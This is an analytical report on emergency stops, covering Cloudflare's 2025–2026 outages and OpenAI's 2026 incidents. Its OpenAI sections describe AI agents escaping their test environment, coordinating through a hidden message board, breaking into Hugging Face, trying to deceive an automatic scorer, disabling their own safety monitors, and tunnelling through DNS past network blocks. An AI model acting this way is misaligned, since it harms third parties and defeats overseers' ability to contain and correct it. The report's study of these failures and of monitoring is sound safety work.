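Stopping distribution of the file would have looked dangerous to engineers who suspected an attack, because Cloudflare updates it often to keep up with attackers' changing methods. But while good and bad files were alternating, halting distribution just after a good one arrived would probably have kept the network running. Later, every part of the database was producing bad files, so a halt alone would not have fixed the failure.

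The misdiagnosis caused only part of the delay. By 13:37 the team was confident that the file was responsible, but it needed another 47 minutes to test an older copy and stop the new ones. In its later plan, *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare admitted that its security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed, but it did not say how many of the 47 minutes this accounted for.

Customers also had trouble reaching their controls, because the dashboard's login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile was down. After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare had promised an emergency way to run the dashboard outside its own network. That would not have been enough in 2025 if the login page still depended on a service inside that network.

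Some organisations made emergency changes to route their traffic around Cloudflare. Doing so restores a website but removes Cloudflare's protection, much as disabling the firewall did in 2019. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for these organisations to ask afterwards, including who had approved the changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

### December 2025: a kill switch on an untried kind of rule

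Cloudflare promised more global kill switches as one of its remedies for the November outage. Seventeen days later, one of its existing kill switches took down a large part of the network.

On 5 December Cloudflare was protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its firewall needed to examine more of each request, so engineers began raising the amount of data it held in memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They released this change gradually. An internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers decided to turn it off.

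To do that, they used a kill switch for firewall rules. They had used it in several past incidents and followed the standard procedure this time. But according to Cloudflare (2025), nobody had applied it to a rule whose action was "execute" before.

Most rules act directly on a request, for instance by blocking it. An "execute" rule runs a second set of rules and later collects the results. The kill switch correctly skipped the second set, so there were no results. The software still tried to read them, crashed, and returned an error to the visitor. This bug had been in the code for years, but it could not appear until someone switched off a rule of this type.

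Unlike the memory change, the kill switch took effect across the whole network almost immediately. Engineers applied it at 08:47 UTC, and within a minute every affected customer was getting errors. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the kill switch at 09:11, and all traffic recovered a minute later. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Customers on its newer software were unaffected because that version did not contain the bug.

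Engineers did not need to turn off the testing tool at that moment, and doing it so quickly was dangerous. The tool was not harming customers, so they could have turned it off in one city first and watched for errors. Pausing the gradual release until the tool was ready would have been even better, although it would have left some customers exposed to the React flaw for longer.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), by the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein, defends kill switches as a way to handle unforeseen problems. But he also argues that every safety feature makes a system more complicated and can create new ways for it to fail. Cloudflare's switch supports both points, since it had helped in earlier incidents before it led to the December outage.

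Hochstein also warns against concluding from two outages close together that Cloudflare had become less reliable. If twelve independent plane crashes happened at random times in a year, the chance of exactly one in each month would be about 0.005%, so clusters are normal. This is a fair point about counting outages, but it is less reassuring about their causes, because both of Cloudflare's outages spread through the same practice of sending new settings to the whole network without a trial.

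### "Code Orange: Fail Small"

On 19 December 2025 Cloudflare announced a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small". At Cloudflare, a Code Orange takes priority over all other work, and the company had declared only one before. Engineers would release settings as gradually as they already released software, make each service cope better when another failed, and improve the company's "break glass" procedures, which give certain employees extra access in an emergency. The company aimed to finish by the end of March 2026.

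Before then, the programme itself caused an outage. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which tells other networks to send it traffic for those addresses. Staff had been removing unwanted blocks of addresses by hand, which was risky, so engineers wrote a task to do it automatically.

The task was supposed to request a list of blocks awaiting deletion, but it left a value in the request blank. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that the database software returned every block belonging to these customers, and the task began deleting them all. Google's disk-wiping automation had failed in nearly the same way when it interpreted an empty list as every machine.

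The deletions began at 17:56 UTC on 20 February. Staff declared an incident at 18:18, and at 18:46 an engineer found the task responsible and shut it down. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total. The task worked through the list bit by bit, so the engineer was able to stop it before it reached the rest.

Cloudflare's engineers were building a system that could have reversed the damage quickly, but it was not ready. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, considers this unavoidable, since a company remains exposed to a known risk until it finishes the remedy. Cloudflare could still have limited the exposure by keeping the manual procedure until the rollback system was ready, though it was replacing that procedure because of manual errors.

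On 1 May 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had completed the programme. Most changes to its settings now go through a system called Snapstone, which releases them in stages, monitors for errors and automatically reverses any that cause them. If a service receives a file it cannot read, it should keep using the previous one. Cloudflare says a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

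The company also built backup ways to log in to 18 important internal services. Previously only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools. On 7 April more than 200 employees practised using the backup logins.

These changes are substantial, and Cloudflare says they would have prevented both outages, but later events provide only limited evidence for that claim. In June 2026 a hardware fault in Dallas caused errors for 20 minutes, and Tech Times reported that the problem stayed local. The same weekend, a fault in some websites' security certificates returned two days after Cloudflare fixed it and lasted another ten hours.

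Other faults affected the controls but not most traffic. Exame's *A internet caiu?* (2026) reports that customers had trouble with the dashboard on 12 June. Albeu's *Cloudflare rikthen funksionimin e panelit të administrimit përpara Black Friday* reports that some could not use it on 26 November, the day before the Black Friday sales. None of these events showed whether staff could reach their emergency controls while the whole network was failing, so the April exercise remains the best evidence that they could.

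### Keeping the controls separate

An emergency control should keep working when the system it stops has failed. Cloudflare broke this rule by putting its own products in front of its staff's tools and its customers' dashboard. This arrangement helps employees notice faults, because they use the products every day. It becomes dangerous only when there is no other way to reach the tools and dashboard.

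Controls that are separate from customer traffic can still fail. In an earlier incident, a technician removing old equipment from a data centre unplugged the cables connecting Cloudflare's main control systems to its other sites. According to Cloudflare, the dashboard failed at once, while customers' websites and the firewall kept working. If a harmful setting had been live then, customers could not have used the dashboard to change it. A control therefore needs more than one physical connection as well as its own login.

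A second way in also gives attackers another target. Twitter's attackers did their damage with tools meant for support staff, and an emergency login that skips the usual checks would be even more useful to them. Giving more than a handful of people access makes it more likely that someone can act at 3 a.m., but it also creates more accounts to steal. Companies can reduce this risk by alerting the security team whenever anyone uses the emergency login, and by limiting it to a few actions such as disabling a component or restoring an earlier setting.

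### Choosing how fast a stop should spread

An engineer can reasonably disable a component everywhere at once if it is doing damage everywhere, but should disable it gradually if it is merely unwanted. In July 2019, every server was already failing, so testing the kill switch city by city would have prolonged the outage to guard against a smaller danger. In December 2025, nothing was failing, and testing the kill switch in one place for even a few minutes would probably have exposed the bug.

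Cloudflare partly accepted this after 2019 by deciding to release firewall rules in stages, except during active attacks. The exception is necessary, but someone has to decide when it applies. The React flaw was urgent, which may have made related work feel urgent too, including the removal of a testing tool.

A circuit breaker can make this decision for automated tasks without waiting for a person. Tuber and Trumic say that Cloudflare will watch for and automatically stop changes that are too fast or too broad, such as the rapid withdrawal of many addresses. Knight Capital needed a similar limit on its trades.

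### Practising on the real thing

Staff need to practise reaching a control and to know what it does to each kind of component. In July 2019 the kill switch worked, but the team was out of practice with the bypass. In December 2025 the engineers knew the procedure well, but they had never switched off the type of rule involved, so they could not have foreseen the problem from their past successes. An exercise like the one in April would have helped the 2019 team much more than the 2025 engineers.

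To address the second problem, engineers need to test switching off one example of every kind of rule, on a small share of live traffic or a realistic copy of the system. These tests are tedious, and a company has to repeat them as it adds new kinds of components. Tests on a copy can also miss faults. Cloudflare had tested the February change on one, but its data was not realistic enough, and the tests did not cover a task that acted without a customer's request.

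### Knowing what the stop leaves behind

Before adding a kill switch for a component, engineers have to decide how the rest of the system should work without it. On Cloudflare's older software, the November fault gave every request a bot score of zero instead of causing a crash, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away real visitors. A kill switch that left every score at zero would have had the same effect. For a bot detector, the best choice is usually to keep using the last working file or, if that isn't possible, to let traffic through. Some customers may prefer to block traffic instead, and Cloudflare has said that it will probably offer them that option for certain services.

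A stop can also leave a task half done. When the engineer ended the deletions in February 2026, some customers had lost only the announcement that directs traffic to their addresses, and from 19:19 they could restore it themselves through the dashboard. Others had also lost some or all of the settings that connected their addresses to Cloudflare's services. For about 300 address blocks, engineers had to resend those settings to every machine on the network, and they finished at 23:03, more than four hours after the stop.

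As a remedy, Cloudflare plans to keep snapshots of the addresses and settings in use, so that engineers can return one customer or all of them to a version that worked. Customers would be unable to change their addresses while a snapshot was in force, but their websites would stay online.

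## OpenAI, May to July 2026: warnings that did not stop an evaluation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that use software tools to work through long tasks on their own) could break into computer systems. The agents left their isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) described the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

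Two weeks before the intrusion began, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation, a test of a model's abilities, but they let the test continue. Cloudflare's engineers, by contrast, lost time in their outages because they did not know which component was at fault.

OpenAI ran the evaluation, ExploitGym, without some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a program OpenAI ran on its own network. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages in Artifactory. These messages and the agents' unauthorised use of the internet were the main early signs of trouble.

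OpenAI set out the sequence in a technical report on 26 August 2026. Times are in UTC.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that stopping the evaluation is not required |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents makes Artifactory fail late in the day |
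| 5 July | Responders find that someone or something has gained administrator control of Artifactory, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume on a rebuilt Artifactory |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 leads responders to begin stopping ExploitGym at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and blocks all new ExploitGym runs |
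| 23 July | Staff report that all work using the main model's family has shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more model from the same family |

The delays below run to 11 July, when the intrusion began, and to 19 July, when responders started to stop the evaluation for good.

| Warning | Time to the intrusion | Time to the stop |
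|---|---|---|
| Observation of about 26 May | 46 days | 54 days |
| Alert of 27 June | 14 days | 22 days |
| Discovery of 5 July | 6 days | 14 days |
| Alert of 19 July | Intrusion already over | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The first delay is harder to interpret because OpenAI says the agents' activity in May occurred during training runs and other research. Stopping then would have meant halting work other than the evaluation.

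### Late May: an observation with no recorded follow-up

OpenAI did not say which team noticed the agents in May, whom that team told, or whether anyone decided to let the activity continue. It did not mention opening an incident at the time.

Much of the background emerged only in the later investigation. An agent had posted the first message on 12 May, asking for a missing file. On 26 May, agents had used other people's leaked logins to create a project on Hugging Face's site, although OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. Training had also sometimes rewarded models for getting around their restrictions.

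Even without any of this, the team could see that something was wrong, because it had watched agents reach the internet during work in which OpenAI did not allow internet access. Isolation was one of the environment's main protections, so its failure was a reason to call the security staff, whatever the agents were doing online. The message board would have been easier to dismiss as a curiosity than the internet access.

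If the team were researchers, they may have had no clear duty to report what they saw. Sailors on the aircraft carriers' flight decks had that duty and could halt operations themselves.

### 27 June: on-call staff let the evaluation continue

The June alert concerned a scan of OpenAI's research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

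The staff apparently did not know that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the evening before and created two accounts with administrator powers. OpenAI says it discovered that break-in on 5 July. It did not say whether the staff had looked for a break-in on 27 June, or who received their advice. "Advised" could mean that somebody more senior made the final decision, or that nobody did and the run continued.

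OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons either. The staff may have considered a network scan normal in a hacking test. Security analysts often close an alert after tracing it to an authorised test, and they are usually right to. But ExploitGym's tasks did not authorise agents to explore OpenAI's own network, so tracing the scan to ExploitGym should have made the staff more concerned.

The staff also had much less to lose by stopping than the engineers at Google, Amazon or Cloudflare did, because no customer depended on the run. Pausing it for a day would have delayed a measurement and given responders time to examine Artifactory, where they might have found the new administrator accounts. OpenAI says its later, much broader pauses were costly and held up its research, but one evaluation run is a small part of that research.

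A severity scale based on visible damage would not have helped them on 27 June, because nothing had broken yet. OpenAI recorded a security incident only after Artifactory failed and its own staff lost a service.

### 4–7 July: repairing the service and restarting the evaluation

Responders handled much of the aftermath of the outage well. On 5 July they found an unauthorised user and unauthorised software in Artifactory, and recognised that the intruder had administrator control. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident.

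They also removed a login that many research jobs had shared, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted the requests that agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory, on 6 July. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed the next day.

This sequence would have been reasonable for an ordinary break-in, but this one came from the workload that OpenAI was about to restart. The repair closed the route that agents had used in June but left in place most of the conditions that had led them to look for one.

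Investigators understood those conditions only later. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Agents rarely gave up on these 198, which made up 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident. The model behind most of the attack had also trained while the first message board existed.

The agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. Later that day they set up a new message board. Rebuilding Artifactory had erased the old one as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a companion to the technical report.

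On 7 July, responders knew that agents had taken over a service inside an environment built to contain them. That was reason enough to ask whether the same agents would try again, even though responders could not have known that Artifactory contained another flaw. The Google Home team made a similar mistake when it resumed a release after explaining only part of the problem. OpenAI did not say who approved its restart or what that person had to check.

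### 19–29 July: a shutdown in stages

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attackers had reached any of its data. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the announcement to the company's own evaluations.

The alert at 12:03 on 19 July was about unusual requests linked to Artifactory's accounts. Responders later traced it to ExploitGym, though OpenAI did not say when. They began stopping the runs at 17:37. This was far quicker than the response to the earlier warnings, but by 14:43 agents had already used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. At 15:59 the agents took control of a machine running Artifactory.

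Pausing all cybersecurity evaluations within two and a half hours of the alert would probably have kept those secrets safe. Responders had reason to suspect the evaluations first, because Artifactory had been central to the incident two weeks earlier.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym completely, cut off the research environment's access to Artifactory and, at first, barred all workloads in that environment from making outbound network connections.

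Shutting down the models themselves took longer. Staff reported on 23 July that everything using the main model's family had stopped. On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and use of the main model and its derivatives, and on 29 July it shut down a little-used model from the same family that staff had since identified. OpenAI did not explain what was left to stop on 25 July. That day's order may have been broader than the earlier one, or the 23 July report may have been incomplete.

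These later stages were less urgent because the network restrictions of 20 July had already reduced what any remaining agent could reach. Still, OpenAI took six days after staff reported the family shut down to find and stop the last known model. It is now developing a tool that will let responders find and halt evaluations by type, agent or task across the company. It evidently lacked a complete tool of this kind in July, so even a responder with full permission might have struggled to stop every evaluation at once.

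### Who knew, and what kind of incident it was

By 5 July, at least two groups inside OpenAI knew about the message board. An internal team had seen it in May, and the on-call staff had found it on 27 June. OpenAI says that neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Those leaders therefore oversaw the repair without knowing about the board, which their on-call staff had found eight days earlier.

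The missing fact changed what the responders needed to fix. An agent working alone has to find each flaw itself, and stopping its run ends the attempt, but agents that share a message board can pass discoveries from one run to the next. A leader who knew about the board would have had reason to ask in how many runs agents had used it and what they had learned from it. OpenAI had kept the old storage, so the messages were probably still readable.

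The on-call staff needed to involve higher management more than they needed extra engineers, but OpenAI has not published any rule that would have required this. The decision of 27 June could have stayed with them simply because they felt able to make it.

The incident also fell between two kinds of work. Security staff look for intruders and close the holes they came through. Safety and alignment staff study whether a model does what its developers intend, and call it misaligned if it doesn't. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, because the agents had compromised a platform, and only later as the result of misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks.

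That classification affected the conditions for a restart. A security team could reasonably approve one after patching Artifactory and replacing its credentials. An alignment team would also have wanted to know why the agents had attacked Artifactory and whether they would do so again when given the same tasks. If only the security team is responsible for the incident, nobody has the job of asking those questions.

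OpenAI now plans to name the teams that must join a response to misaligned behaviour and to specify who may pause the activity, isolate systems and approve restoration. This implies that the authority to make these decisions was not clear enough in July, although OpenAI did not say who had held it.

### Would an earlier stop have prevented the intrusion?

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote in its technical report only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a companion post published the same day that they "should have". It did not claim in either statement that an earlier response would have protected Hugging Face.

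A pause in evaluations on 27 June, followed by repairs, might only have changed when the intrusion happened. In early July, evaluations stopped for a time around the outage and OpenAI repaired the faults it had found, but the agents were back on the internet about a day after the restart.

Stopping only the run that caused the June alert would have done even less, because agents in other runs could have continued the work. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, later identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board and about 700 that took part in the attack.

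A longer stop on 5 July, with stricter conditions for restarting, would have had a much better chance of preventing the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that carried it out were working on evaluations that OpenAI had restarted. If OpenAI had kept those evaluations off until it had cut the agents' connection to Artifactory, it would have closed the route they used. OpenAI blocked that connection on 20 July, within a day of the alert, so the measure did not require new technology. A longer stop would have slowed research, but OpenAI accepted such a slowdown two weeks later.

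The effect of a stop in May is harder to judge. Stopping then could have prevented the main model from training alongside the message board. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common during one of that model's training runs. But OpenAI thinks the behaviour first arose from training in which agents were meant to collaborate, and a model without access to the first message board might have learned to create one anyway.

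OpenAI also says its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The company improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so detecting the same incident is an easy test. A page alone would not have been enough, since the on-call staff received an alert on 27 June, investigated it correctly and still left the run going. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that makes pausing the default.

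### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned work. It also says the evaluation ran without the protections in its public products. OpenAI's automatic reviewer flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions when the company ran it on some of their recorded work. This helps explain how the agents got so far, but not why people who had seen warnings let them continue.

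Simon Willison, a software developer, was more sympathetic about the weak monitoring. He could see how staff might miss a few agents leaving messages in file names, because a company training a new model presumably sets it thousands of tasks at once. He added that this explained the lapse but did not excuse it. His explanation fits the weeks when nobody noticed the board, but not late May or 27 June, when employees did.

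The sharpest criticism concerns OpenAI's response after the outage. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams called it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI had not added monitoring once it knew that its agents were exploiting Artifactory. OpenAI's list of measures for 5 and 6 July includes repairs and restrictions but no extra monitoring, which supports his criticism. Monitoring Artifactory more closely would have been a modest precaution and could have revealed the new message board three days before the intrusion.

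The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher about the people involved. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he accused staff of repeatedly seeing the message board and deciding not to interfere or tell anyone above them. Staff did see the board and decide not to interfere on 27 June. But OpenAI did not say that anyone made a decision in May, and leaders could have been unaware in July even if staff had tried to inform them, because a report could have gone to the wrong manager or to one who did not see its importance.

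According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, a lawsuit by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment without enough supervision. The warnings of May and June are good evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen another escape onto the internet, but weaker evidence that it could have foreseen a break-in at another company.

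### A report by the company concerned

The only detailed account of OpenAI's decisions is its own. It includes damaging facts, among them the advice of 27 June, which few outsiders could have discovered. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had credited its security team with discovering the activity and described the test environment as "highly isolated", but had not mentioned the earlier warnings or the outage. Its updates of 28 and 29 July also omitted them.

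Outsiders checked some of the findings, but hardly any of the human decisions. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the observation in May, the advice of 27 June, the repair of 5 July and the alert of 19 July. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the technical findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

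Even within those limits, the outside review changed the account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had first said that they did it to obtain the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. A similar review of the staff's messages from 27 June might change the account of that decision too.

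OpenAI describes the August report as focused on technical lessons, and is still reviewing how it responds to misaligned behaviour. A wider search for similar activity continues, and could turn up warnings that the report left out. By early October the company had notified more than 100 organisations and was analysing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*. A notice does not necessarily mean that agents broke into the organisation's systems.

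Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. These records would let outsiders check the technical history, but investigators would need internal messages or the on-call staff's own accounts to learn why the staff thought the evaluation could continue. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that other states have asked the company to preserve its documents.

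## OpenAI, August to November 2026: pausing by default

On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a suspicious evaluation did not have to stop, and it continued. Since August, the company has expected staff who receive a serious alert about an AI agent to pause the work if they cannot show within a set time that the alert is false.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the procedure on 18 August, and OpenAI gave a fuller description on 26 August in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack. The procedure's first publicly known test came on 20 September, when an agent reached the internet during training. The alert came within minutes, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

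### From the alert to the pause

The process begins with a monitor, a second AI model that checks the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and its tool use. The monitor looks for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around security controls. Before the July attack, OpenAI focused this monitoring on its internal coding agents more than on research runs. It now aims to cover every task in which a model has tools.

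OpenAI set two separate limits of 30 minutes, one for telling staff about a problem and one for checking it.

| Period | Starts when | Should end with | If the time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The monitor picks up worrying activity | An alert to security and research staff | OpenAI has missed its goal, but nothing stops |
| Verification | The safety, security and research teams receive a page | A conclusive finding that the alert is false | The teams should pause the activity |

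If both periods last the maximum time, an agent can keep working for an hour after the monitor first detects it. That is still much faster than on 19 July, when responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation.

For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour. They may end the experiment immediately, and the 30 minutes only limit how long they can wait.

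OpenAI worded the duty to pause softly. Responders "have the option" to end an experiment, and the teams "are expected" to pause it if they cannot clear the alert. The sailors on the aircraft carriers had a plainer obligation to suspend flight operations. OpenAI's duty also falls on three teams together, so each could wait for another to act, as with Knight Capital's warning emails. The rule would be stronger if one named person had to order the pause when the time to clear the alert ran out.

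### True alerts about authorised tests

The rule depends on what counts as a false alert, which OpenAI's plan does not define. The network scan of 27 June was real, but it came from an authorised test. If an alert is false only when the activity did not happen, the staff would have had to pause the test. If an alert also counts as false when the activity seems harmless, they could have closed it and let the test continue, as they did.

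The stricter reading is safer because responders can usually tell within half an hour whether a scan took place, but not whether the agents behind it are dangerous. But it would also cause more unnecessary pauses, especially during tests in which agents are told to behave like hackers.

OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviour that staff must escalate, which should settle some of these cases. Its examples include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. Either example would have applied on 27 June, even though nothing had broken yet.

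The new protocol also covers misbehaviour that employees notice themselves. It would have given the team that saw agents using the message board in May a procedure for reporting what they saw.

### If nobody answers the page

OpenAI said in August that it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the staff it paged did not respond within "a short period of time", but it did not say how long that would be.

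Toyota's assembly line follows the same principle, but the team leader there has to clear the fault, not just show up. OpenAI's planned mechanism depends only on whether someone responds, so a responder could prevent the automatic stop by acknowledging the page and then investigate for two hours. A timer that staff could cancel only by recording why the alert was false would cover slow decisions as well as missed pages.

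### Who recommends, decides and oversees

Above the responders, OpenAI has a slower system for deciding which safeguards its models need. The *Preparedness Framework* sets out most of it. The framework grades dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

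| Who | Role |
|---|---|
| Responders who receive a page | May end the experiment |
| Safety, security and research teams | Should pause the activity unless they show that the alert is false |
| Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company | Assesses models and safeguards, and recommends what to do |
| Company leadership | Approves or rejects the group's recommendations |
| Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Oversees those decisions |

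The August plan does not require responders to consult the last three before ending an experiment. This is sensible, because a committee would struggle to meet within 30 minutes on a Sunday. The advisory group and the board committee reviewed the July attack and the remedies afterwards, as part of OpenAI's normal safety governance.

The division is less clear once a run has stopped. In August OpenAI had not finished deciding who had authority over each step in handling misaligned behaviour, from ending an activity to approving its restart, although responders already had the option to end an experiment.

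The slower system could work well for restarts, which the advisory group would recommend and the leadership would approve. To avoid discouraging small pauses, OpenAI could let the responding teams restart a single run and use the slower system only after a pause that affects many runs or follows a containment failure.

### Replaying the July attack

OpenAI claims that the new monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. If so, the teams could have used their full 30 minutes and still had most of a day to stop the evaluation.

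If the warning had come only a little more than a day ahead, though, it would have been too late to prevent some of the harm. Agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. About 44 hours earlier, they had run code inside a customer's workload at Modal, a cloud company. It is unclear from OpenAI's claim whether the page would have come before that.

Because OpenAI had revised the monitor after studying this attack, a better test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had not seen, mixed with many harmless runs. OpenAI gave no false alarm rate with its claim, so the replay does not show how often the monitor would interrupt legitimate research.

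The monitor may also miss an agent whose written reasoning is misleading. Fortune cites research, some of it from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, showing that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its goals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make concealment less likely. Checking how agents use their tools provides some protection, because an agent that leaves a plan out of its reasoning still has to carry it out. Agents can also interfere with the monitoring itself. In October, OpenAI disclosed that some had disabled or weakened it during internal coding work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

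A replay also cannot test how staff would respond to the page. OpenAI learned more about that part of the procedure in September.

### The agent that asked a chatbot for help

On Sunday 20 September, an agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of web pages. According to Teknofilo's *Un agente de IA de OpenAI burló el aislamiento del entorno*, which follows OpenAI's incident report, the search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent tried other search engines and then a public chatbot. The network blocked its attempt to open the chatbot's website.

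The agent then found that it could still send requests to the internet's address directory, the Domain Name System (DNS). OpenAI had filtered DNS requests less strictly than ordinary web traffic. Through a domain service, the agent could put a question for a chatbot into a DNS request and receive the answer in the reply. It asked for the capital of France and got "Paris". It also sent some of the clues, but eventually said that it could not reliably name the blogger.

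Teknofilo gives these times from OpenAI's report. The deadline at 10:32 follows from the August rule, counting from the alert.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent receives its first reply from outside through DNS |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system raises an alert of the highest priority |
| 10:05 | A person confirms that they are reviewing it |
| 10:32 | The 30 minutes for verification run out |
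| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand |

OpenAI met its notification goal with 18 minutes to spare but missed the pause deadline by about two hours. Nobody could have shown that the alert was false, because the agent had reached the internet.

Staff expected the training run to stop automatically, and it did not. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) was therefore partly right to report that the kill switch had failed. But there was also confusion over whether the run should have been stopped at all, so Teknofilo considers "a kill switch that failed" too simple a description. A working switch would have been enough only if it acted without waiting for staff to agree.

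The automatic stop that OpenAI had announced in August might not have helped either. It was meant for cases in which nobody responded, but in September someone responded within three minutes. Staff then needed to know who had to decide and what the rule required. OpenAI had promised 25 days earlier to clarify those decision rights.

The delay seems to have done little damage, since the agent spent its time online on a question about a blogger. But at 10:05 the reviewer could not have known what else the agent would do with the connection. Other OpenAI agents had used unauthorised internet access to attack Hugging Face two months earlier. Stopping meant losing some training, which is a small loss compared with that risk.

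The monitoring caught the breach but also had faults. The monitor sometimes rated the severity of the agent's outside requests too low because the chatbot had returned nothing useful, although the requests had left the network. A request can carry stolen data out even if nothing useful comes back, so a monitor should not treat an unhelpful reply as a failed escape. A separate detector for DNS traffic did not cover this training environment.

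### The wider pause

OpenAI first stopped the affected run. According to its explanation, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), it then halted all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further with simulated attacks. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised what the agent did.

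Stopping so much work was reasonable, even though the agent had only asked a chatbot a few questions. OpenAI had justified its training on two assumptions, that models could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any that did. The first had proved wrong, and other runs might have had the same gap. The company had no good reason to treat those runs as safe until engineers had checked them.

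The stated scope also fits the danger fairly well, because a model without tools cannot send a DNS request. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI systems that improve themselves, described a broader stop. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as writing that "all inference" for the most capable models had stopped. Inference means running a model to produce output, with or without tools.

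This was the second such pause in less than three months. The first began in late July and lasted about two weeks. OpenAI announced better isolation on 18 August, but an agent found another way out a month later. This weakens the case for restarting as soon as engineers have closed the known gap, so OpenAI's decision to search for further weaknesses before restarting was at least as important as repairing the DNS filter.

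After the September incident, OpenAI added two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked the agent's route. It also limited DNS requests to certain domains and record types. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI later said the pause lasted 11 days, so it must have started around the day of the incident, before the company announced it on 25 September.

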